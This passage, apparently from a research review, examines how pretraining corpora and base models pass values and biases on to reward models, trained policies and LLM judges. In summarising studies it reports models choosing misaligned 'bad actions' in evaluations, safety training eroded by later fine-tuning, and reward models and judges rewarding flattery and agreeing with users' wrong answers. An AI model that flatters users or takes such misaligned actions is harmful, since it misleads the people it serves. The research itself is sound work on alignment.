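The text clearly influenced the models' choices, and the documents about good behaviour helped even in situations they didn't cover. But the size of the effects would have been hard to predict. Text about good behaviour lowered the rate of bad choices by 36 points, while a similar amount of text about bad behaviour raised it by 6. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so much about rogue AI that adding more makes little difference.

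A prediction based on the corpus could get even the direction of an effect wrong. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same instruction tuning and then the same direct preference optimization. Afterwards, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour chose bad actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The documents about good behaviour still had a benefit. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose bad actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

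The researchers pretrained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also measured only language models. However, the final stage trained all four models on the same 270,000 preference pairs. Comparing each model's probabilities before and after that stage would give four implicit rewards from models pretrained on different text.

### Removing unsafe text

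Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that language models pretrained only on safe text were less safe. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures. They then gave the models ordinary safety training and fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effect of safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the fine-tuning.

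| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Unsafe pages rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| Refusals of harmful requests added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Tags marking unsafe passages reduced the rate further, to about 8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model trained only on the safest pages did worse because it had never seen unsafe material and so couldn't learn how to respond to it. That may have left it less able to refuse. A researcher who predicted a less violent model from a low count of violent words would have missed this.

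The improvements came mostly from text written by AI systems. The refusals also demonstrate the desired behaviour directly, which makes them more like instruction-tuning data than ordinary web pages. So the lower rows show that developers can teach safer behaviour during pretraining, but they give little evidence about the values a model learns from what people happen to publish.

### Correlations between corpora and answers

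Pretraining many models is expensive, so other researchers have compared existing models with open corpora. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) searched five corpora for documents related to 32 US Supreme Court cases. A language model rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision. The researchers then compared the answers of eight language models with these ratings and with public opinion surveys. The models' answers agreed strongly with the corpora but not with the surveys.

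Only two of the eight models, both versions of OLMo, had been trained on exactly the corpus they were compared with. For Llama 3, the researchers used RedPajama, an open collection that only approximates its training data, and they listed the corpora of Gemma and GPT-4o as unknown. Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the eight models studied. If its ratings were skewed toward its own opinions, its agreement with the corpus would look stronger than it was.

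Ceron and colleagues compared each model with its own training data on eight policy issues, but the similarity of the corpora limits what the comparison can show. The corpora's positions had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, while the answers of the pretrained Olmo 3 had a correlation of 0.92 with its main corpus, Dolma 3. Any corpus that has a correlation of 0.96 with Dolma 3 must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.77 with Olmo 3's answers, even if Olmo 3 was not trained on it.

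A better test would focus on the issues where corpora differ. Ceron and colleagues found clear differences in how strongly The Pile and Dolma 3 favour an open foreign policy and oppose liberal economic policy. One could predict that Pythia, trained on The Pile, would differ from Olmo 3, trained on Dolma 3, in the same way. But Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its correlation with its corpus was 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93.

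Tracing individual answers back to the corpus is no more conclusive. *One Model, Many Morals* found few matches in OLMo 2's training data, and most were in the model's explanations, not its final decisions. A shared phrase may show where the model learned to word an argument without showing where it learned the judgment.

### What makes prediction difficult

The most basic obstacle is that companies rarely publish their corpora. Nobody outside Google and Meta can count the words that Gemma and Llama were trained on, or check whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was predictable from them.

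Synthetic text makes it harder to say whose values a corpus contains. Maini and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite unsafe pages. A page about a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The conversation used facts from the web, but its moral framing came from Llama and the researchers' instructions. One can still use a dictionary to count the words in such a page, but can't attribute them to the people who wrote the original.

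The order of the text can also matter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write short moral reflections on about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. The reflections followed a written set of principles and made up about 0.55% of the training text. One language model with 3 billion weights was trained on them throughout pretraining, and another only during midtraining, the last stage. Both models learned from exactly the same tokens.

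In tests on moral dilemmas, the model trained on the reflections from the start put truthfulness and justice first. The model trained on them late put learning and creativity first, as did a model never trained on them. Two models trained on the same text can therefore end up with different values. Early training on the reflections also reduced risky choices by 19 percentage points more than late training did. With a smaller model and a corpus of 100 billion tokens, this advantage was only about 4 points.

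Tice and colleagues got a different result when they added documents about good behaviour late. After the same further training, a model trained on these documents throughout pretraining chose bad actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one trained on about a tenth as many at the very end. The two studies' results may differ because these documents described AI systems making much the same choices as in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues' reflections never mentioned the test dilemmas. Late text may be enough to teach a specific behaviour but not a general ordering of values. Both studies tested language models, so it is unknown whether order matters for reward models.

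Finally, the effect of a text isn't proportional to its length. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

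In conversation, the two versions endorsed the charter about equally, so the researchers' conclusions about the model's values depended on whether they asked it or observed its choices. A few well-placed examples had more effect than a body of text thousands of times larger, though they would hardly have shown up in a count over the whole training set.

### Predictors other than word counts

Researchers have had more success using a network's internal activity to predict the effects of later training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained language models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each changed the models' behaviour on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between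 the network's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45.

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used internal activity to predict how Olmo 3's values would change during direct preference optimization. They made these predictions from the preference data without any training, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

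These results are a reason for caution about dictionaries, which also identify values by wording. But neither study predicted the effects of pretraining, and both measured language models. Their methods also need a network that already represents values, so they can't predict from the corpus alone what a new network will learn.

### A test that could fail

An open corpus and an open training recipe are enough to test every step from text to reward. Researchers could make two equally large versions of Dolma 3, with more advice forums in version A and more local news in version B. They would use a moral-language dictionary to find sentences about each value, then have people or a classifier count only the approving ones, because a dictionary doesn't distinguish praise from mere mention.

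Before training anything, researchers would publish a ranking of the values by how much more often corpus A praises them than corpus B does. Ranking the values within a single corpus would be too easy a test, since almost any corpus might praise care more than sanctity. The researchers would also state what counts as failure, for example a rank correlation below 0.9 between the predicted and measured changes.

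They would then pretrain four base models on each version, identical except for their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the documents. From each base model, they would train three reward models on the same preference pairs, again with different seeds, for a total of 24. All 24 would share a vocabulary and so split words into the same pieces, avoiding a problem that complicates comparisons of Llama and Gemma.

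Each reward model would score the dictionary's words as answers to questions about the best and the worst thing in the world. Each value's score would be the median percentile of its words for "best" minus their median percentile for "worst", which removes the advantage of words that score well as answers to any question. The measured shift would be the average score for the A models minus the average for the B models.

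The table shows an invented prediction and two invented results. The first two columns of numbers list the number of approving sentences per million tokens, and the logarithm of their ratio determines the predicted order.

| Value | Corpus A | Corpus B | log(A/B) | Shift, result 1 | Shift, result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 300 | 150 | +0.69 | +8 | −5 |
| Fairness | 240 | 200 | +0.18 | +1 | +1 |
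| Sanctity | 50 | 50 | 0.00 | +2 | −2 |
| Loyalty | 80 | 110 | −0.32 | −3 | +4 |
| Authority | 60 | 150 | −0.92 | −7 | +2 |

In result 1, only fairness and sanctity are in the wrong order, and the rank correlation is 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orders would do at least this well, so a random order would pass about 4% of the time. In result 2, the correlation is −0.8, which refutes the prediction. Praise for care is twice as common in corpus A, but its reward models favour care less.

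Comparing seeds shows whether these shifts are larger than chance would produce. Suppose that, after averaging over each base model's reward models, the scores of base models trained on the same text have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two groups of four base models then has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/4), or about 1.1. The shifts for care would be well beyond this in both results, so even result 2 would suggest that the text matters, though not in the way the dictionary predicts. The 24 reward models wouldn't count as 24 independent cases, because those built on the same base model share whatever it happened to learn.

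The prediction would also fail if every shift were smaller than about 1 point. The researchers would then need to check the base models' log-probabilities for the same words. If those differed as predicted, the text influenced the base models, but preference training removed the difference. If they didn't, either the change in the corpus was too small or the dictionary measured the wrong thing.

A third version of the corpus could help identify the problem by using the same dictionary words as A, in the same numbers, but in sentences that criticise what A praises. A plain word count predicts no difference between the two versions, so a consistent difference between their reward models would show that stance matters and that counting words is not enough.

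Saved checkpoints could show when a difference first appears. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracked stereotyping across the checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. But early and late checkpoints from one run can't replace matched models, because competence changes along with values. OLMo 2 1B's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose from 52% before training to 64% near the end of pretraining.

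Computing time is the main obstacle to repeating pretraining. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of Nvidia H100 processor time. If computing time is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens would take about 900 hours, and eight such models would take about 7,000. Minder and colleagues used models of this size for their smaller experiment, where the benefit of early text was much weaker, so a negative result at that scale would be little evidence about larger models.

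Researchers could start with less compute by training reward models from the networks that Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues have released. The pair trained on the same tokens in a different order would be especially useful. Both networks saw the same word counts, so any prediction based on those counts must be the same for both. A consistent difference between their reward models, beyond what random seeds produce, would therefore show that word counts can't fully determine the values a reward model inherits.

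## How much of the inheritance does preference training remove?

Finished reward models built on Llama and Gemma rank words like "freedom" and "love" differently, but their developers also used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models, changing only the base model, and saved copies during training to see whether the difference faded. The difference between the Llama and Gemma models largely faded with enough preference pairs, but a substantial difference remained when they added a third base model, Qwen.

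### Training Llama and Gemma on the same pairs

The researchers trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the Bradley–Terry loss, two passes over the data and identical settings for both. They trained each model on about 77,000 preference pairs from a public collection compiled by Skywork and, in separate runs, on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a checkpoint and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever.

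In the Skywork runs, the gap in agency and communion was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the next few, then mostly stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, around step 3,200 of 9,578. At 16 preference pairs per step, the models had seen about 51,000 pairs by then and hadn't finished their first pass through the data.

Until then, both models' rankings had been moving toward each other. The Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rank "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

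The gap may stop closing because the inherited leaning is hard to change with preference labels, or because training has stopped changing the model much. The second explanation is at least partly right. By step 4,000, the Llama-based model's ranking of tokens had a Kendall correlation of about 0.75 with its final ranking, and the Gemma-based model's about 0.85, which means that about 88% and 93% of token pairs were already in their final order. Once a model orders its training pairs correctly, further training will do little to close the gap if few of those pairs set freedom against love.

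More preference pairs helped. In the Unified Feedback runs, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and the choice of dataset mattered little. But the larger runs also trained for longer (about 13,000 steps for 106,000 pairs, compared with about 1,600 for 13,000 pairs), so the benefit could come from longer training instead of more varied pairs. The plateau in the Skywork runs is evidence against this explanation, because repeating the same pairs didn't help there. Training for sixteen passes over the smallest set would directly test whether longer training helps.

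### Qwen and the regularised models

The reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Training on the Skywork pairs didn't narrow its gap with the others and may have widened it, and the gap remained after about 100,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. The 100,000-pair figure comes from Llama and Gemma on one contrast, so developers can't use it as a general guide to how much preference data they need.

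These small reward models are also crude. At the end of the Skywork run, the highest-scoring answer to the question about the greatest thing ever was "ERCHANTABILITY" for the Qwen-based model, a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", which appears in software licences, and "groot" for the Llama-based model. Median ranks over many dictionary words are safer evidence than the top-ranked answers.

Christian and colleagues also tested Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and found a large gap between them. That group had kept the base model's output matrix alongside the scalar head and added a penalty that preserves the network's ability to generate text. This might protect an inherited leaning. The score is u · h, where h is the hidden representation and u is the head's weights. If the network must still predict text through its old output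 matrix, h has to stay close to what pretraining produced, and Llama and Gemma presumably represent "love" and "freedom" differently. Preference training can still change u, but it has less room to change h.

This explanation is a conjecture, because the regularised models learned from a different mixture of data and nobody has reported training two matching models on the same 630,000 pairs without the penalty.

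The controlled runs restricted training in another way, by using low-rank adaptation. This method freezes each original weight matrix W and learns only a correction to it:

W′ = W + sBA,

where s is a fixed scale, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. For a matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, the correction has 192,000 adjustable numbers instead of 9 million, or about 2%. Training all the weights might remove more of the leaning with the same labels. It might also just fit the training pairs sooner and leave the gap where it was. The controlled runs can't tell these apart, and they used only small networks.

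### The same persistence in language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern in language models during preference training. (Christian and colleagues cite the paper under another title, *Inside you are many wolves*.) It uses a psychological model of politeness. Somebody has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker picks from eight replies, and the model assumes that the probability of each reply is proportional to exp(αU), where

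U = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × presentation.

Information measures how well the listener could infer the true rating from the reply, and kindness measures how high a rating they would infer. Presentation measures how well the reply conveys the balance between honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. People who try to be both honest and kind about a bad cake tend to choose indirect replies such as "not amazing". Researchers can estimate how a speaker trades off these aims by fitting the weights to many replies.

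Murthy and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B models on each of two preference datasets with each of two algorithms, for a total of eight runs. The datasets were UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. The algorithms were direct preference optimization and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model.

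The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback moved both models towards information, and HH-RLHF moved both towards kindness. But Qwen still put more weight on information than Llama did, and less on presentation, whichever dataset and algorithm the researchers used. Both studies found early changes and a lasting difference between base models. Murthy and colleagues tested only two base models, both already instruction-tuned, so they couldn't tell whether the difference began in pretraining.

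### Leanings that come from the labels

Some faults of reward models come more obviously from the preference data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in four reward models built on Gemma and Llama, all trained on the Skywork collection. For each feature, they used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs.

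The reward models scored the answer with more of the feature higher in more than 60% of cases overall, and in 89.5% for list formatting. Their rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The rankings differed on more than 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer used list formatting, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the labels.

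Their measure records which answer scored higher but not by how much, which makes that hard to establish. Suppose two answers differ only in jargon and labellers choose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when that answer scores higher by log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. A reward model that fitted the labels perfectly would then prefer jargon in every such pair, but only by that small margin. A high rate of preference therefore shows a consistent leaning, which could still be weak.

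The study also reports averages over the four reward models, so it doesn't separate the labels' contribution from that of the base models. An imbalance in the labels makes them a likely source of a preference for jargon. To confirm this, researchers would have to retrain from the same base model on balanced labels and find that the preference disappears.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier version was trained on three preference datasets about other tasks, and the later one was also trained on HH-RLHF. Before the HH-RLHF training, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text with other features held constant. Afterwards, it scored 2.09 points higher. Preference training can evidently reverse a leaning when the labels address that value directly.

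Even so, the later model disagreed with 26% of the 160,800 labels it had trained on. The table divides the pairs by whether each version agreed with the human label. The last column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, which Revel and colleagues used as an independent judge, agreed with the human label.

| Earlier version | Later version | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
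| Agreed | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

Many of the labels behind the 26% may be noise, so the figure may overstate how often pretraining overrode them. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the two answers in 73% of all pairs, so the last column evidently covers only the other 27%. Disagreement was also more common when the rejected answer had good qualities or the chosen one had bad ones.

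Revel and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo, though trained independently, might share an idea of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the labellers'. Similar pretraining text could produce such an idea, but the researchers couldn't test this because they had no access to the text. New human judgments on the 18% would help, because if most people agreed with the reward model, the original labels were probably mistakes.

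### Adding pairs against a bias

To remove a known bias, a developer can add preference pairs that target it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the chosen answer was ranked above the rewritten one, along with some ordinary examples.

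The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and their scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the models had favoured lists about as much as people did, and flattery less, so training pairs that penalised these features pushed the models too far against them.

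New pairs could also suppress a leaning inherited from the base model, so this success doesn't prove that the labels caused the biases. The origin may not matter to a developer who only wants to remove the bias. But general-purpose pairs seem inefficient for this if it takes 100,000 of them to shrink one difference between two base models. A few thousand pairs that contrast freedom with love might do more, though nobody seems to have tried this.

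Developers can also change the base model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that Llama 3 models were the base for half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024, and that replacing them with the best alternative of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%. A developer who switches for performance will probably also change the reward model's inherited values without choosing the new ones.

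### Removing a direction from the network

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They write pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as a long and a short correct solution to the same problem, and record the hidden representation just before the scalar head. Subtracting the average for the short answers from the average for the long ones gives a direction, p, which they scale to length 1. They then remove that direction from every representation:

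h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, nothing along p remains. Because the score is u · h, the new score is

u · h′ = [u − α(u · p)p] · h.

The correction amounts to giving the scalar head different weights, so it can change how the reward model uses a feature but can't add a distinction the network doesn't already make.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and the head's weights are (1, −0.5). A long correct answer at (0.9, 1.0) scores 0.4, which is lower than the 0.5 for a short wrong answer at (0.5, 0). If p is (0, 1), the correction removes the length term, and the correct answer scores 0.9 while the wrong one still scores 0.5. In a real network the two features may overlap, and then removing length also removes some information about correctness.

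Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. The oldest favoured long answers. The developers of several newer ones had tried to remove that bias, and those models too often scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. All five penalised expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

Correcting the reward models for length and doubt reduced both biases. For the oldest model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and did not change after the doubt correction. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

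The best correction strength varied from model to model. In another test, the researchers measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for a stated confidence level (low, medium or high) and whether the answer was correct. At α = 1, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for a Skywork model built on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for one built on Llama.

The method failed on flattery. Fein and colleagues took only questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, apparently because the network's representations of agreement and correctness overlap.

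They also found that the reward models were sensitive to the style of particular language models, which the same kind of correction is unlikely to fix. For each answer, they compared its probability under one language model with its probability under a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and the reward models' scores was weak, about 0.1 on average, but its absolute value was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some language models. This sensitivity could come from AI-written answers in the preference data or from the base model.

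*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) proposes two other repairs for models whose preferences flip when text is reworded without changing its meaning. The first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's activity into many simpler features, to identify unstable features and then suppresses them. The second trains a small extra head to adjust the score.

None of these studies tried to remove a contrast such as the one between "freedom" and "love", and it isn't clear what success would look like. Developers correcting a length bias have a defensible target, since a wrong answer shouldn't beat a correct one because it is padded, but there is no such target for the balance between "freedom" and "love". Deleting the direction that separates the two words would also leave the reward model less able to prefer a warm answer when a user needs comfort. A developer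 would have to choose a balance and could then train toward it with targeted preference pairs.

### What reaches the trained policy

A reward model matters mainly through its effect on the language model it trains, which has its own pretraining history. In the earlier formula for drift-penalised training, the reward model's leaning multiplies the starting model's odds, and a larger β, which means a weaker penalty, increases its effect. Suppose the starting model is 12 times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom". The table gives the odds after training with three invented reward models.

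| Reward model's leaning | Odds of "love" to "freedom" at β = 1 | At β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Love" scores 0.5 higher | 20 to 1 | 89 to 1 |
| None | 12 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| "Freedom" scores 0.5 higher | 7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

Weakening the penalty reduces the policy's inherited lean if the reward model leans the other way, increases it if the reward model leans the same way, and has no effect if the reward model is neutral. Developers have a reason to pair a policy and a reward model that lean the same way, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reinforcement learning results depend on whether the two come from the same model lineage, and Fein and colleagues report that matched pairs do better.

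It is hard to find experiments that train policies against reward models differing only in their base model and then test the policies' values. Murthy and colleagues' PPO runs give one hint, because they all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3. Those four runs ended close together, at about 0.7, on a measure of the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project, where 1 is all honesty. Under direct preference optimization, where each policy supplies its own implicit reward, Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed lower. The shared reward model may have made the policies more alike on this measure, but their weights on information and presentation didn't converge in the same way.

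In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' values throughout post-training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights on example answers, then applied preference training, updating all the weights in both stages. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

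Training on example answers had a large and early effect. Real conversations with a chatbot, for example, raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF usually had a much smaller effect, which Bhatia and colleagues call minimal. That slightly understates the effect on answers about climate change, where PPO raised support by 20 points and another method raised it by 27.

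The researchers suspected that the preference data contained little to learn from, because most chosen and rejected answers took similar positions and differed in style. So they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, direct preference optimization raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supporting answers were labelled as preferred, the direction the model already leaned. When the opposing answers were labelled as preferred, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO still moved the model by at most 2 points, which the researchers attribute to the drift penalty, since a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

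A strong penalty can protect a policy from its reward model's leanings, since even labels with a clear position hardly changed the policies. But it does so by preserving the leanings of the policy's starting model. Bhatia and colleagues trained all the weights, so low-rank adaptation can't explain why the policies changed so little.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much contrary data it takes to undo a leaning. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of typical Democratic and Republican survey answers, so that the copies ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. They then trained each copy again on new mixtures.

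A second round of fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers brought every copy back to the middle. Direct preference optimization on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and the extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Some copies trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, never reached the middle on any mixture. GRPO learns from differences in reward among a model's own sampled answers, so it has almost nothing to learn from when a model always gives the same answer. The researchers created these leanings by fine-tuning, so leanings from pretraining could be easier or harder to remove.

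Google's Gemini models provide some evidence from a much larger scale. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Google's example answers, without the later training. The resulting models performed very similarly to the released ones on safety tests. These tests didn't measure the balance between values like freedom and love. If the pattern holds more widely, a policy's values depend mostly on its pretraining and its example answers, and a reward model's inherited leaning has less influence than its role in training suggests.

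### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly replace the scalar reward model with a language model that reads the answers and a set of written criteria, then gives a verdict in words. This judge keeps its output matrix, so its verdicts come directly from the probabilities it learned in pretraining and later tuning. It may not go through a further stage of preference training that would weaken an inherited leaning.

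Judges from different companies probably don't share one set of values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave language models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. Most models put more weight on care and fairness than the Americans did, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. The models differed systematically between companies, and each company's larger models were further from the human ratings. The models judged people's actions rather than chatbots' answers, so this is only indirect evidence about how they would grade answers.

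Judges also have biases like those of reward models. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a leading Skywork reward model highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it tested. Judges may also favour answers from their own model family, which *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) calls family bias. If a judge and a policy come from the same company, this bias would reward the policy for staying as it is.

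Unlike a scalar reward model, a judge can take written instructions about what to value. Murthy and colleagues told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or to make the listener feel good, and the instructions shifted the models' replies more than similar instructions shift people's. Elle found that scalar reward models hardly responded to roughly comparable prompts. Written criteria for weighing independence against relationships might therefore override a judge's inherited leaning, but only on the matters they cover.

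Liu and colleagues found that values can also spread through material that doesn't mention them. They had language models with opposite political, religious or educational leanings answer 5,000 questions from tests of mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models' responses to survey questions showed some of the leaning of the model that had produced their training answers. The study used answers rather than preference labels, so it is unknown whether a judge that labels preference pairs about mathematics would pass its values to a reward model in the same way.
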